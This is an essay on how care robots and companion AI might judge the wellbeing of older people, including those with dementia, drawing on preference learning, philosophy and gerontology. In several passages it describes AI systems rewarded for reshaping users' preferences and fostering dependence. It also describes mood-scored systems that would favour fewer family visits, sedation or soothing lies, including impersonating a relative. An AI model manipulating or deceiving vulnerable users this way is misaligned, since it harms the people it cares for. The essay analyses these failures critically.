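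More data won't settle which of these is true. The estimate of −2.2 has a standard error of about 1 after ten offers and about 0.1 after a thousand, so the robot could estimate precisely how often Ruth says no but still couldn't determine why. Pain is also not the only possible explanation. With β at −1, the same refusals would imply that Ruth prefers walks by 2.2 and reliably chooses what she likes least. This is absurd, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule it out.

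*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for factors that affect people's choices but don't appear in the data. Averaging over these factors can give an estimate that is wrong in every situation. If Ruth's hip hurts on half of all days, she will accept about 10% of walks on bad days and 69% on good ones, or 39% overall. The model then scores a walk 0.4 below rest, a mild preference for resting that she doesn't have on either kind of day.

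A system could instead estimate a range of possible values for the walk. According to *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), methods that do this still lose information because they treat each choice separately, even though the same hidden factor may affect several choices. If Ruth's hip is bad this morning, it will probably be bad this afternoon, so the system should consider two refusals on the same day together.

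Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest improving the model of how people choose by assuming that they make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a habitual answer counts for less than a considered one. If Ruth said no without turning down the radio, that would then be weaker evidence than if she said no after a long talk. This seems right, but she could think for an hour and still say no because of her hip.

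Ruth prefers to stay in her chair while her hip hurts, so a robot that leaves her there this afternoon is giving her what she wants. But the robot would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't care about walking, because it would then have no reason to find out whether anyone could treat her hip.

### Inferring goals while helping

A robot could treat its uncertainty about what the user wants as part of the problem it has to solve. In an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine share one reward function, but the machine starts out unsure what that function is. It assigns a probability to each thing the person might want and adjusts the probabilities as it watches what she does. It then takes the action with the best expected result, which may be one that helps it learn more about what she wants.

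This machine learns very little from Ruth's refusals. If it puts the chance that she is in pain at 20%, and expects her to refuse nine times in ten whether or not she is, its estimate will still be 20% after a year of refusals. It has to ask her to find out. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses assistance games to decide when an agent should ask.

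The agent compares the expected benefit of an answer with the burden of asking. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that offering to ring the doctor is worth 10 if Ruth is in pain and −4 if she isn't, because she hates fuss. Leaving her alone is worth 0, and asking about her hip subtracts 1 for the interruption.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 |
| Offers to ring the doctor straight away | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 |
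| Asks, and offers only if she says it hurts | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 |

The robot asks. If Ruth says nothing hurts and it believes her, another question has nothing to gain, so it goes quiet.

But Ruth has told nobody about her hip, and might well not tell a robot. If she would admit to the pain only half the time, the expected value of asking is 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so asking is no better than staying silent. The value of asking therefore depends on the robot's model of how she answers. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the need for a model that predicts a person's responses as one reason why few people have used assistance games to train assistants. It tested its method in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps someone build a structure without having seen the design.

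Helping someone construct a building is easier than helping them through an afternoon, because a building is finished at some point. The conversational version of the game has the same limitation, because the user speaks first, with some intention in mind, and the reward arrives when the conversation ends. Ruth hasn't asked for anything, so the game would have to be extended to a machine that decides whether to start a conversation, and include the possibility that she wants nothing from the machine.

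In these games, what the person wants is also fixed, hidden and authoritative. The main objections to using preferences as a guide to wellbeing are that people's preferences lack at least one of these properties.

### Preferences formed without the facts

People sometimes want things because of false beliefs. Ruth may turn down physiotherapy because she thinks nobody can do anything for a hip at her age. Her refusal is sincere but based on a mistake, and going along with it does her little good.

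The usual reply is that a system should aim at what Ruth would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It also faces the difficulty that Heathwood raised with caviar and experimental music, since the informed Ruth may be a different person with different tastes. Her robot would also have to guess what this person wants. It is usually much easier for a care system to tell Ruth about the treatment and wait for her answer, which will express her own informed preference.

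This works only if the system informs her honestly. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) describes a language model that writes first-person health stories for older readers, as if by someone like them. The 31 older adults in the study found the stories more relatable and relevant when the model tailored them to the reader's goal and obstacle. A story about an 84-year-old woman whose hip improved might change Ruth's mind. But if the model made the woman up, the story gives Ruth hope without evidence to support it.

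### Preferences that have shrunk to fit poor options

Full information does not correct adaptive preferences, which are one of Nussbaum's reasons for distrusting satisfaction as a measure. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what is within reach. The fox's preference changes without his awareness, which is why Elster thinks it a poor guide to his welfare. Amartya Sen made the same point about poverty. People who have been deprived for long enough may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfied desires will understate their deprivation.

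Older people in care have many occasions to adapt their preferences to what is available. A resident might like a bath before bed, but the evening shift is always too short-staffed to give her one. After a year she stops asking, and after three she tells the interviewer that bath times aren't important to her. Her answer is entered accurately in the inventory. A robot that watches her choices would never observe her choosing an evening bath either, because nobody offers one.

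An inventory's design can add to the problem. In *Identifying Important and Feasible Items from the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory-Korean*, Shin and Kwon (2024) asked 22 experts and 12 care consumers to score all 72 items for importance and feasibility. Knowing what is feasible is useful for a home, but if it kept only the feasible items, it would stop asking about the wants it fails to meet.

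The objection is powerful but easy to abuse, because almost everyone's preferences have adapted to something. A woman of 84 who no longer wants to climb mountains has adapted to what her knees allow, and it would be impertinent to tell her that she secretly still wants to. If a robot may discount a preference whenever the person's options are limited, it may discount nearly anything an old person says. Elster's contrast helps a little, because Ruth may have thought about her losses and decided what to care about now. But the robot would need to know her history to tell whether she did, and a robot that arrived last month doesn't know it.

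Serene Khader gives a more practical answer in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, which is about development work with deprived women. She treats a preference as suspect when it is at odds with a person's basic flourishing, when she formed it in bad conditions, and when she would probably give it up in better ones. Even then, Khader thinks outsiders should work out with the person what would improve her life, rather than simply override her preference. In the nursing home, this would mean offering the evening bath for a few weeks, with no pressure to accept, and then asking the resident again. If she still doesn't want it, there is little reason left to suspect her preference.

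The contented Ruth passes this test, because she knows what else she could be doing and could do it. A preference-based account can include much of Khader's answer, because the person still makes the final decision. But it needs some idea of basic flourishing to determine which preferences to examine, and that idea comes from a list.

### Preferences that the system has changed

A companion AI that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a standard training method can then reward the system for doing so. They model a person's preferences as a reward function that changes over time and that the system's actions can influence.

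Suppose that Ruth now rates a week of unwanted conversation at −2 and a quiet week at 0. The first week of conversation would get her hooked on the robot's company, so she would rate each later week of conversation at +1. Over four weeks, talking scores −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, while silence scores 0. A system that adds up how she feels at each moment will therefore talk, even though Ruth would now rate those four weeks at −8.

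Counting only her original preferences does not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A machine designed to serve his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

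| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores everything her earlier self objected to |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can hold her to wants she has outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to change for the better, and may still push her |
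| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves her preferences to develop as they would have done anyway | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still influence her, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of her, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

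A rule that permits only inaction is useless for most assistants, but it is close to ideal for the contented Ruth, provided that the machine has an option to do nothing, which the reminiscence robot lacks. It would be bad for the depressed Ruth. She may recover and wish that somebody had persisted, but the robot must keep away as long as one version of her, the depressed one, would rather be left alone.

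Two sets of experiments have since tested whether AI companions change what people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. The gap was 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people given the relationship-seeking versions ended the month 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future and reported 6 points more sadness at parting, while their emotional and social health was no better.

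About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happens to one extra person for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This result is awkward for preference-based accounts of wellbeing, though not for hedonist ones, because people wanted the AI more but got less from it.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that people's preferences changed after a conversation of only five minutes. They randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. In the month-long ChatGPT trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media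 Lab, preferences also moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Some of this may be ordinary learning. People who had talked to the chatbot rated it as more supportive than they had expected, and a preference that changes because someone has learned something is better informed. The five-minute effect may also fade, because Shi and colleagues measured it straight after the chat. Kirk and colleagues gave a separate group a single conversation and found no effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. Their four-week result is harder to explain as learning, because people who were discovering that they enjoyed something would not enjoy it less each week.

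Neither team studied older people in particular or trained a system to change anyone's preferences, but the experiments show that the opportunity to do so exists. Kirk and colleagues add that developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where a relationship-seeking manner is most appealing.

A defender of preferences can reply that Ruth also has preferences about how she changes. She may be glad that a friend once got her interested in birdsong but appalled at the idea of a machine making her need it. If her wishes about influence count too, the system should ask before trying to change her habits and give little weight to wants it has produced. This doesn't settle every case, because her views about influence can also be influenced. But people help each other without having solved this problem, and Carroll and colleagues think machines might also reach acceptable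 compromises.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the preference-based approach starts from the wrong place, so they would not repair it in this way. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Ruth may prefer the chair to the walk because she loves the programme, or because she doesn't want to trouble the neighbour who would have to go with her. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but only in the second would she be delighted if somebody offered to pay the neighbour. A system has to know her reasons to predict what she wants in a new situation.

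One proposed model of choice has three stages. A person judges the options by each of the things she values, weighs these judgments against each other, and then decides. Sometimes the second stage fails. If Ruth were choosing between moving in with her daughter and staying independent, she might be unable to say that either was better or that they were equal. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it represents her as preferring one option or valuing them equally.

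Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions in narrow settings, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another and a single score does little harm. A reward function is probably also adequate for deciding how close a robot should come to someone's wheelchair. It isn't adequate for a companion that stays for years, because the user's preferences will conflict and change in that time.

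One proposal would replace the user's preferences with the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that what she wanted in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her see the options clearly and leaves the decision to her. It respects the values behind her requests, lets them develop without manipulating them, and won't help her harm other people. Proponents argue that developers already work this way without admitting it, because people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy them.

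This describes fairly well the robot one would want in Ruth's living room, but it leaves open who writes the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake should negotiate it, and in eldercare that includes manufacturers, care homes, insurers and worried relatives as well as Ruth. ElliQ's code of ethics is already a standard for a role, and it commits the robot to creating opportunities for human company. A negotiated standard could easily end up as an objective list of what is good for Ruth, whether or not she wants it.

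The best defence of preferences starts from a concession by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who propose an alternative to them. They accept that a good assistant must still learn what each user prefers, and much of its quality depends on how carefully it does so. Their other proposals, such as allowing for gaps in a person's preferences and limits on her time to think, can be used to improve a theory of preferences as well as to replace one.

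The system has to act on somebody's view of what is good for Ruth, and hers is the best available, even though her preferences may be a flawed measure of it. The designer has never met her, her daughter isn't there in the afternoons, and the robot detects little more than a chair and a radio. Ruth knows more about her afternoons than any of them, and she has to live with the result.

None of the objections seriously weakens this defence when Ruth is contented, because she has the facts and other options, and she liked the radio long before the robot came. The objections are stronger when she is depressed, but even then they mostly support asking her again, telling her something she didn't know or getting a doctor to see her, rather than forcing her to walk round the park. The defence is much weaker when Ruth has dementia, because it depends on her being able to say what she wants and correct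 the robot when it misunderstands her.

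## Users with dementia and the people who decide for them

Ruth, who has dementia, was once a keen walker. Suppose that she now enjoys sitting in her chair and listening to the radio, and that the prospect of living this way would have appalled her at 70. A system that follows her preferences has to choose between her earlier ones and her current ones, and she can't explain which she stands by.

Doctors and courts usually follow a fixed order, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. The surrogate, the person deciding for the patient, first looks for an advance directive, which contains instructions the patient left while she could still make such decisions. If she left none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, trying to work out what she would have decided given her past values and choices. The surrogate turns to her best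 interests only if nobody knows enough about her past, and in practice these have tended to mean general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 instead has the decision-maker consider past and present wishes together without ranking them.

Courts developed the fixed order for cases like that of a permanently unconscious patient, and it suits such patients because they have no new wishes. It suits Ruth less well because she has at least one new wish, to keep listening to the radio.

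### Decisions made before the illness

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for the earlier self. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. Someone who decides how others should treat her if she gets dementia is doing that, so he thinks her decision still binds, even if she now wants the opposite. Dworkin rejects the view that we should respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, since we let people smoke even when they agree that they would be better off stopping. That view would give little weight to the choices of someone with serious dementia, and not much more to instructions she wrote years before, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

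Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions and later begs for one. Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood if he begs because he finds he wants to live, since he has changed his mind while still in charge of his life. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be horrified after recovering to learn he had been given blood, Dworkin thinks the transfusion would violate his autonomy.

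Suppose Ruth wrote at 70, "If I get dementia, take me out every day, whatever I say at the time." Once her dementia is serious, Dworkin's argument gives her carers a reason to take her out even when she protests. He calls such consequences austere and allows that carers might have stronger reasons, such as ordinary humanity, to let her stay in.

Most people leave no such note, and Dworkin doesn't accept their habits as a substitute. What he calls precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision, made with the person's present circumstances in mind. If others chose for her because a choice fit her old habits, they would be shaping her life for her. So a robot can't treat Ruth's forty years of walking as an instruction from her, however complete the step records are.

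Her history could still bear on what is good for her. In his later book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin separates experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having what one values come about. A woman who once loved playing with dolls gains nothing from a doll she can't enjoy. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, looking after it makes sense for his sake even after his death. If Ruth walked because she liked it, her interest in walking ended when she stopped liking it. But if she thought that keeping active was part of living well, Dworkin would say she still has that interest. A system would have to know why she walked to tell which applies, and a pedometer doesn't record that.

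### The woman in the chair

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, defends the patient's present interests in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). She points out that people tend to overestimate how bad an illness or injury will make their lives. Many then adapt, and many people with dementia find satisfaction in a life they would once have rejected. They may also forget the values behind their earlier instructions and come to care about other things. Dresser wants surrogates to look carefully at how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject any that would be painful or distressing.

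Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives that would shorten life when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. A walk is a much smaller matter, but the point about prediction applies to it too. At 70, Ruth may have been wrong about what sitting by a radio at 84 would be like.

Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, goes further and argues that past desires are never relevant to what is good for a person now. Her example is Rupina, who asked not to be treated for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Rupina now has the disease, is mostly happy, fears dying, and catches pneumonia. Dworkin's reasoning implies that going without antibiotics would be best for her. Hawkins replies that an autonomous choice can still be a mistake, since people sometimes choose a goal carefully, achieve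 it, and find themselves no better off. She leaves open whether respect for Rupina might require following the directive anyway. She also warns that happy patients like Rupina are not typical, and that many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious.

Dresser's point is in some tension with the worry that people come to want less when their options are poor. The nursing-home resident who stopped wanting an evening bath had also adapted, and the home deserves no credit for that. But Ruth's carers can use Khader's remedy, which is to improve the options and ask again. They can take her as far as the gate on a few fine days and see how she responds. Dresser's standard permits this as long as it doesn't upset her.

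### What she still cares about

Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that dementia leaves people with more than sensations to enjoy or dislike, though both sides can make it sound otherwise. She disputes Dworkin's premises that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska explains that Dworkin's concept of the capacity for autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe firmly in helping others but be too confused to do so without support. Jaworska thinks that her values keep their authority, and that the surrogate's job includes supplying the practical ability she has lost.

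This changes how to interpret Ruth's refusals. If she still tells visitors with pride that she never missed a day's walking, her "no, thank you" may mean only that she can't work out where her shoes are or how she would get home. A system following Jaworska would then remind her daughter to put the shoes by the door and find someone to go with her. If Ruth no longer mentions walking but keeps asking whether anybody needs a hand, the walk no longer matters, and she might like to help fold the washing.

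It is hard to tell a value from a passing want. A craving for a biscuit and a conviction that one ought to be useful can both lead to a request, and a speech recogniser may not distinguish between the two. But the conviction tends to recur in different settings, and a person feels ashamed of failing to live up to it. Someone who has known Ruth for years might notice this fairly quickly.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the earlier self or the present patient should take priority when a person can no longer value anything. Jeff McMahan gives priority to the earlier self, whose interests belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life. Jaworska argues that a substantial interest of the present patient should outweigh a minor one of the earlier person. Her example is a patient who once had a weak preference to die and now has a great deal to gain from living. *Remaining True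 to Ourselves* presents a position between the two camps, in which past values can still count for someone who now values only simpler things.

The table turns each of the main views into something a system could follow.

| View | Instruction | Data it needs | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Carry out the decisions she made about life with dementia, and otherwise serve her overall interests, including her old convictions | A statement written for these circumstances, and her reasons for what she used to do | Daily walks if she asked for them in advance. Without a note, it depends on why she walked |
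| Dresser | Do what makes her present life go well, and avoid what distresses her | Her current choices and reactions, and her medical condition | The radio, with an occasional offer that stops if she dislikes it |
| Jaworska | Find out what she still values and help her act on it | Conversations over weeks, and people who can interpret them | A walk with company if walking still matters to her, and otherwise whatever does |

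The philosophers chose cases of life and death, where a directive can decide how a whole life ends, but Ruth's robot is deciding about one afternoon. Spending a Tuesday in a chair at 84 hardly spoils her life as a walker, whereas she will feel the interruption. Unless she left clear instructions, her present interests carry more weight than her past ones, and the best reason for getting her out is evidence that she would still care about going.

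### How steady her answers are, and how well others guess them

Asking people with dementia what they want would be of little use if they answered at random. Lynn Friss Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch interviewed 51 people with cognitive impairment and their family carers for *Are Persons With Cognitive Impairment Able to State Consistent Choices?* (2001). The participants with impairment scored between 13 and 26 on a common 30-point test of memory and thinking, which covers mild to moderate impairment. They gave consistent answers about their preferences and about how far they wanted to take part in everyday decisions. A diagnosis is therefore no reason to stop asking people what they want. The study doesn't show how long their answers stay consistent as the illness advances, and consistent answers can still be mistaken.

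Relatives seem to underestimate how much these preferences matter. In *Understanding Discrepancy in Perceptions of Values* (2011), Allison Reamy and colleagues asked 266 people with mild to moderate dementia how important five things were to them in their care, including autonomy, safety and not being a burden. They also asked each person's family carer to answer on that person's behalf. On average, the carers rated all five as less important than the people with dementia did.

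The best-known figure for how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes comes from research on medical treatment. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want in hypothetical illnesses 68% of the time, whereas guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

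The 68% figure may not hold for everyday choices such as walks and radio programmes. Relatives often see each other's daily habits and may judge these preferences better, though they may also remember a parent as she was ten years ago. Their mistakes matter more once a machine acts on them. A daughter who suggests a walk during a visit can see from her mother's face that she doesn't want one and drop the subject. If the daughter has instead entered "daily walk" as a goal in an app, the robot will keep suggesting a walk every afternoon.

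In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed using software to predict which treatments a patient would want. Their "personalized patient preference predictor" would be a language model that developers train further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Surrogates could then consult it about treatments the patient can no longer discuss. The proposal included no results on real patients. The idea is attractive because relatives often guess wrong and, unlike the model, can have a stake in the answer.

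A model trained on Ruth's letters would be biased towards the past, since nearly everything she wrote dates from before her illness. It would probably recommend a walk. Its prediction of what Ruth would have decided is not a decision by Ruth, so under Dworkin's distinction it lacks the authority of one, even though the model looks ideally suited to applying his view. At most the prediction is evidence about her interests, as is her reaction to the radio this afternoon.

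### Who sets the goals

Family carers have clear ideas about what such systems should do. For *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, Moharana, Panduro and colleagues spent six months with dementia support groups and day centres, then ran workshops in which 13 family carers, aged 62 to 85, designed robots. Three nursing students also took part. Five of the ten designs were mainly meant to relieve carers of repetition, such as answering the same question twenty times in a ten-minute drive.

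One carer, Kenneth, looks after a wife who has dementia, cancer and diabetes. She isn't motivated to be active, so he designed a robot that would encourage her and lead her exercises. She had also begun to want more than ten popsicles a day, the only food she enjoyed at the time. Kenneth imagined a robot that would bring her a few and then tell her firmly that she could have no more until the next day. The robot would be what Moharana and colleagues call the "bad guy", while he could sympathise with her. Another carer wanted her robot to have the doctor's voice, because her husband disliked taking his pills.

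Kenneth is hard to blame, because he is exhausted, his wife's diabetes is real, and arguing with her makes them both miserable. But his robot serves both of them, and all its prompts would sound as if they were only for her benefit. Nobody with dementia designed a robot in these workshops. If Ruth's daughter had attended, she could well have designed the exercise robot.

In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) examine this conflict of interests through 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers. The groups discussed invented cases. In one, Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved more and raised her leg. Her robot reminds her, but she resists and isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. In another, Louis, 75, plays poker online through his robot and doesn't let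 it tell his family when he falls. His relatives want to reprogram it to stop him playing poker and to tell them about his falls.

Many of the older participants were happy for Marie's robot to inform the nurse, because they saw little point in having it otherwise. The older participants were more willing to accept this monitoring than the other groups, though a few called it unethical or "Big Brotherish". One professional carer suggested a gentler arrangement in which the nurse and patient look through the printout together.

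Participants were warier about relatives. Some professional carers suspected that Louis's family wanted to protect their inheritance, while some older people thought the family had a fair claim to intervene if it would have to deal with his debts. Several participants wanted his sons to make the decisions rather than his daughters-in-law, even though the women did much of the caring. A linked app usually doesn't distinguish between relatives and gives control to whoever set up the account.

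Jenkins and Draper recommend that everyone agree in advance on what the robot may do and whom it may share information with. They also see a dilemma for manufacturers, because a domineering relative can take over a robot that adapts to each user's wishes. They accept limits on an older person's autonomy now if these protect her autonomy later, and they put safety before companionship.

The argument from later autonomy is reasonable for Marie, who may walk freely for years once her ulcers heal. It is weaker for Ruth, whose dementia will probably leave her less able to run her own life whatever the robot does. She also can't renegotiate an agreement as the other characters could. Monitoring compliance only makes sense if there is something to comply with. If the app contains a target of three outings a week, it will report a week she enjoyed by the radio to her daughter as three missed outings.

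ElliQ's rule that the user must first agree to a carer's goal is a weak safeguard for someone with dementia. A user might agree in the morning to take daily walks and have no memory of agreeing by noon. A better rule would treat the user's agreement as lasting only as long as they go along with the plan.

Care homes and payers set goals less directly. A home chooses a robot partly to suit its staff, but the robot may suit neither the staff nor the residents. For *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) interviewed a carer in a Chinese nursing home who had tried a robot for toileting residents. Residents had to lie still in a set position and the robot rubbed their skin, so the staff went back to doing the work themselves.

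Governments fund such machines to meet their own goals. Li describes a Japanese programme that began in 2013 and aimed to help older people live self-sufficiently. New York wants ElliQ to reduce loneliness, and Ohio rewards nursing homes that use a preference interview. These bodies influence which robot Ruth gets and which results its maker has to show, though they don't program it. Those results are unlikely to include whether she spent an afternoon listening contentedly.

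### When expressions are the main evidence left

As dementia advances, Ruth may lose the ability to say how she feels or what she wants. Interviews stop working, her old instructions are little help in judging whether today's soup is too hot, and relatives can only guess. Her smiles, frowns, cries and gestures, such as pushing a hand away, become the best evidence of how she is doing and her last means of objecting to other people's plans. Dresser thinks carers should rely on a patient's words and behaviour when these show that her preferences have changed.

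Trained observers can make a fair attempt at this. In 1996, M. Powell Lawton and colleagues published a scale for nursing-home residents with Alzheimer's disease. An observer watches a resident for ten minutes and rates how long she shows emotions such as pleasure, anger, anxiety and sadness. The scale also includes interest, which is useful for Ruth, who might follow a concert with her eyes or a tapping foot without smiling once.

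A system goes wrong when it treats these signs as the whole of Ruth's good. Suppose her daughter visits for half an hour, which Ruth loves, and Ruth then cries for fifteen minutes because her daughter has gone. If each minute earned the therapy robot's points for mood (+2 for positive, +1 for neutral and −3 for negative), the visit would score 60 − 45 = 15. The same 45 minutes spent staring blankly at the wall would score 45. A system that learned from these scores and could influence the family's calendar would favour fewer visits. Yet on Jaworska's view the tears may show that Ruth still values her daughter, which is a reason to arrange more visits.

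A system guided by a mood score would also favour whatever works quickly. It would have brought Kenneth's wife her tenth popsicle, and it would drop Marie's reminders about her leg, because the discomfort is immediate and the infection is a month away. Heavy sedation would score well on any measure that counts only distress, which is Sparrow's point about the morphine.

A system that measures wellbeing by how calm someone looks would also reward deception. Family carers told Moharana and colleagues that correcting someone with dementia never works. If a woman asks to go home when she is already there, it is kinder to say that it is too dark to drive and suggest staying the night. Most people would forgive her husband for that lie. But if a machine learned to calm her by saying whatever worked, nothing would limit it to harmless lies. Some of the carers wanted robots that spoke in the carers'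 own voices. The woman might sit happily all afternoon with a robot she mistook for her daughter, and the system could not tell from her face that anything was wrong.

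## Telling chosen rest from pain, low mood, apathy or a fall

A woman who looks calm in her chair may be enjoying the radio, or she may be in pain, depressed or apathetic. If she has slid to the floor, a sensor may register her fall as rest too. A care system should leave her alone if she is enjoying the radio and respond otherwise, so it needs to tell these cases apart. Its designers also need to decide whether sitting is itself a problem. If they think inactivity harms older people, they will treat even chosen rest as something to correct.

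### Whether older people should keep busy

Gerontologists have disagreed about this since the early 1960s. In 1961 Elaine Cumming and William Henry set out disengagement theory, which holds that older people and society naturally withdraw from each other. According to Thorsen's *The paradoxes of gerotranscendence* (1998), the theory treats withdrawal as satisfying for the older person as long as nobody interferes. Activity theorists replied that society pushes old people out and that most would otherwise carry on much as before. They also thought activity was good for body and mind.

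A robot built on disengagement theory would leave Ruth in her chair, and one built on activity theory would keep inviting her out. Both theories describe older people in general, so they are a poor basis for a decision about one woman. Cumming later accepted that disengagement varies from person to person, and activity theorists came to consider whether people want the activities they do. With those changes, neither theory supports leaving her alone or inviting her out as the robot's default.

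Rowe and Kahn's (1997) definition of successful ageing keeps the activity theorists' ideal. It has three parts: avoiding disease and disability, keeping up physical and mental function, and staying engaged in social and productive activities. This works like an objective list. The contented Ruth's afternoons count against her on the third part, however healthy she is. In *Ethical implications of the promotion of elder volunteerism*, Martinson and Halpern describe critics' worry that such ideals divide older people into those who meet them and those who don't.

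Ekerdt (1986) argues in *The Busy Ethic* that activity seems so obviously good because it helps people who have valued hard work all their lives justify a life without it. They praise leisure that resembles work. Being busy also justifies rest, so a retired man who has spent the morning on errands can nap in the afternoon without feeling he has to explain himself. Ekerdt thinks marketers, journalists and gerontologists all help to sustain this ethic, and the same could probably be said of companies that make care robots today.

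His argument also suggests that systems that learn preferences by asking could be misled. Ekerdt notes that retirees may keep a mental list of activities ready for anyone who asks, and that some may be exaggerated or made up. If Ruth tells a robot that she likes to keep busy, she may be giving the respectable answer. Yet the men in the study Ekerdt worked on overwhelmingly named freedom and relaxation as the main advantages of retirement. In *Task of time in retirement*, Ekerdt and Koss also cite interview studies in which retirees prize control over their own time.

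The Swedish sociologist Lars Tornstam went further and argued that a wish for solitude can be part of ageing well. In *Gero-transcendence* (1989), he claimed that what gerontologists call disengagement is often a positive development towards a less materialistic and more "cosmic" outlook, usually followed by greater satisfaction with life. His later book *Gerotranscendence* describes people who choose their company more carefully, lose interest in unnecessary socialising and need more time for contemplation. One retired schoolteacher told Thorsen that being made use of had once mattered most to her, but she no longer wanted it.

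Thorsen doubts that a universal inner drive explains such changes. People may attach less importance to what they have lost, which would make their contentment an adaptive preference. *Quo Vadis Gerotranscendence?* also reports criticism that the theory lacks empirical support and may not hold in every culture. Even if the theory is right, it wouldn't cover most people, since *How to Promote Gerotranscendence in Older Adults?* cites an estimate that only about 20% spontaneously reach high levels of this outlook. Designers can learn from Tornstam that withdrawal is sometimes healthy, but they can't assume that a quiet 84-year-old woman has reached a higher stage of life.

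### Sitting, solitude and health

People who sit more tend to die sooner. *Dose-response associations between accelerometry measured physical activity and sedentary time and all cause mortality* (Ekelund and colleagues, 2019) pooled eight studies in which about 36,000 adults wore activity monitors. The most sedentary quarter died at about 2.6 times the rate of the least sedentary quarter (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.6). The participants' average age was 63, so the figure may differ at 84.

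Part of this gap exists because illness makes people sit more. To reduce this effect, *Device-measured sedentary time and intensity-specific physical activity*, a study of British adults, excluded people with heart disease, cancer or respiratory disease and all deaths in the first two years after the measurements, but it still could not rule the effect out. *Intensity-specific physical activity and mortality in 147,414 adults* explains that an undiagnosed disease can make someone less active well before it kills them. For a monitoring system, a recent drop in activity is therefore more interesting than a long habit of sitting, because the drop may be an early symptom.

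The kind of sitting may also matter. In *Metabolomic signatures connect and mediate sedentary time-driven mortality risk*, heart patients who watched more television were more likely to die, but those who spent more time driving or at a computer were not. Results also differ between groups. *Sedentary Behavior and Health Consequences* describes a study of 83,034 Japanese adults in which people who sat for at least eight hours a day had higher mortality than those who sat for less than three, but only among men. Another study, of 10,233 older adults, found higher mortality among people who sat for at least five hours a day and exercised little.

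This evidence reasonably supports telling Ruth about the risks of sitting all day and helping her move if she wants to, but only weakly supports interrupting a particular radio programme. The studies compare people's usual days, not single afternoons, and Ruth may have spent the morning in the garden before sitting by the radio for three hours.
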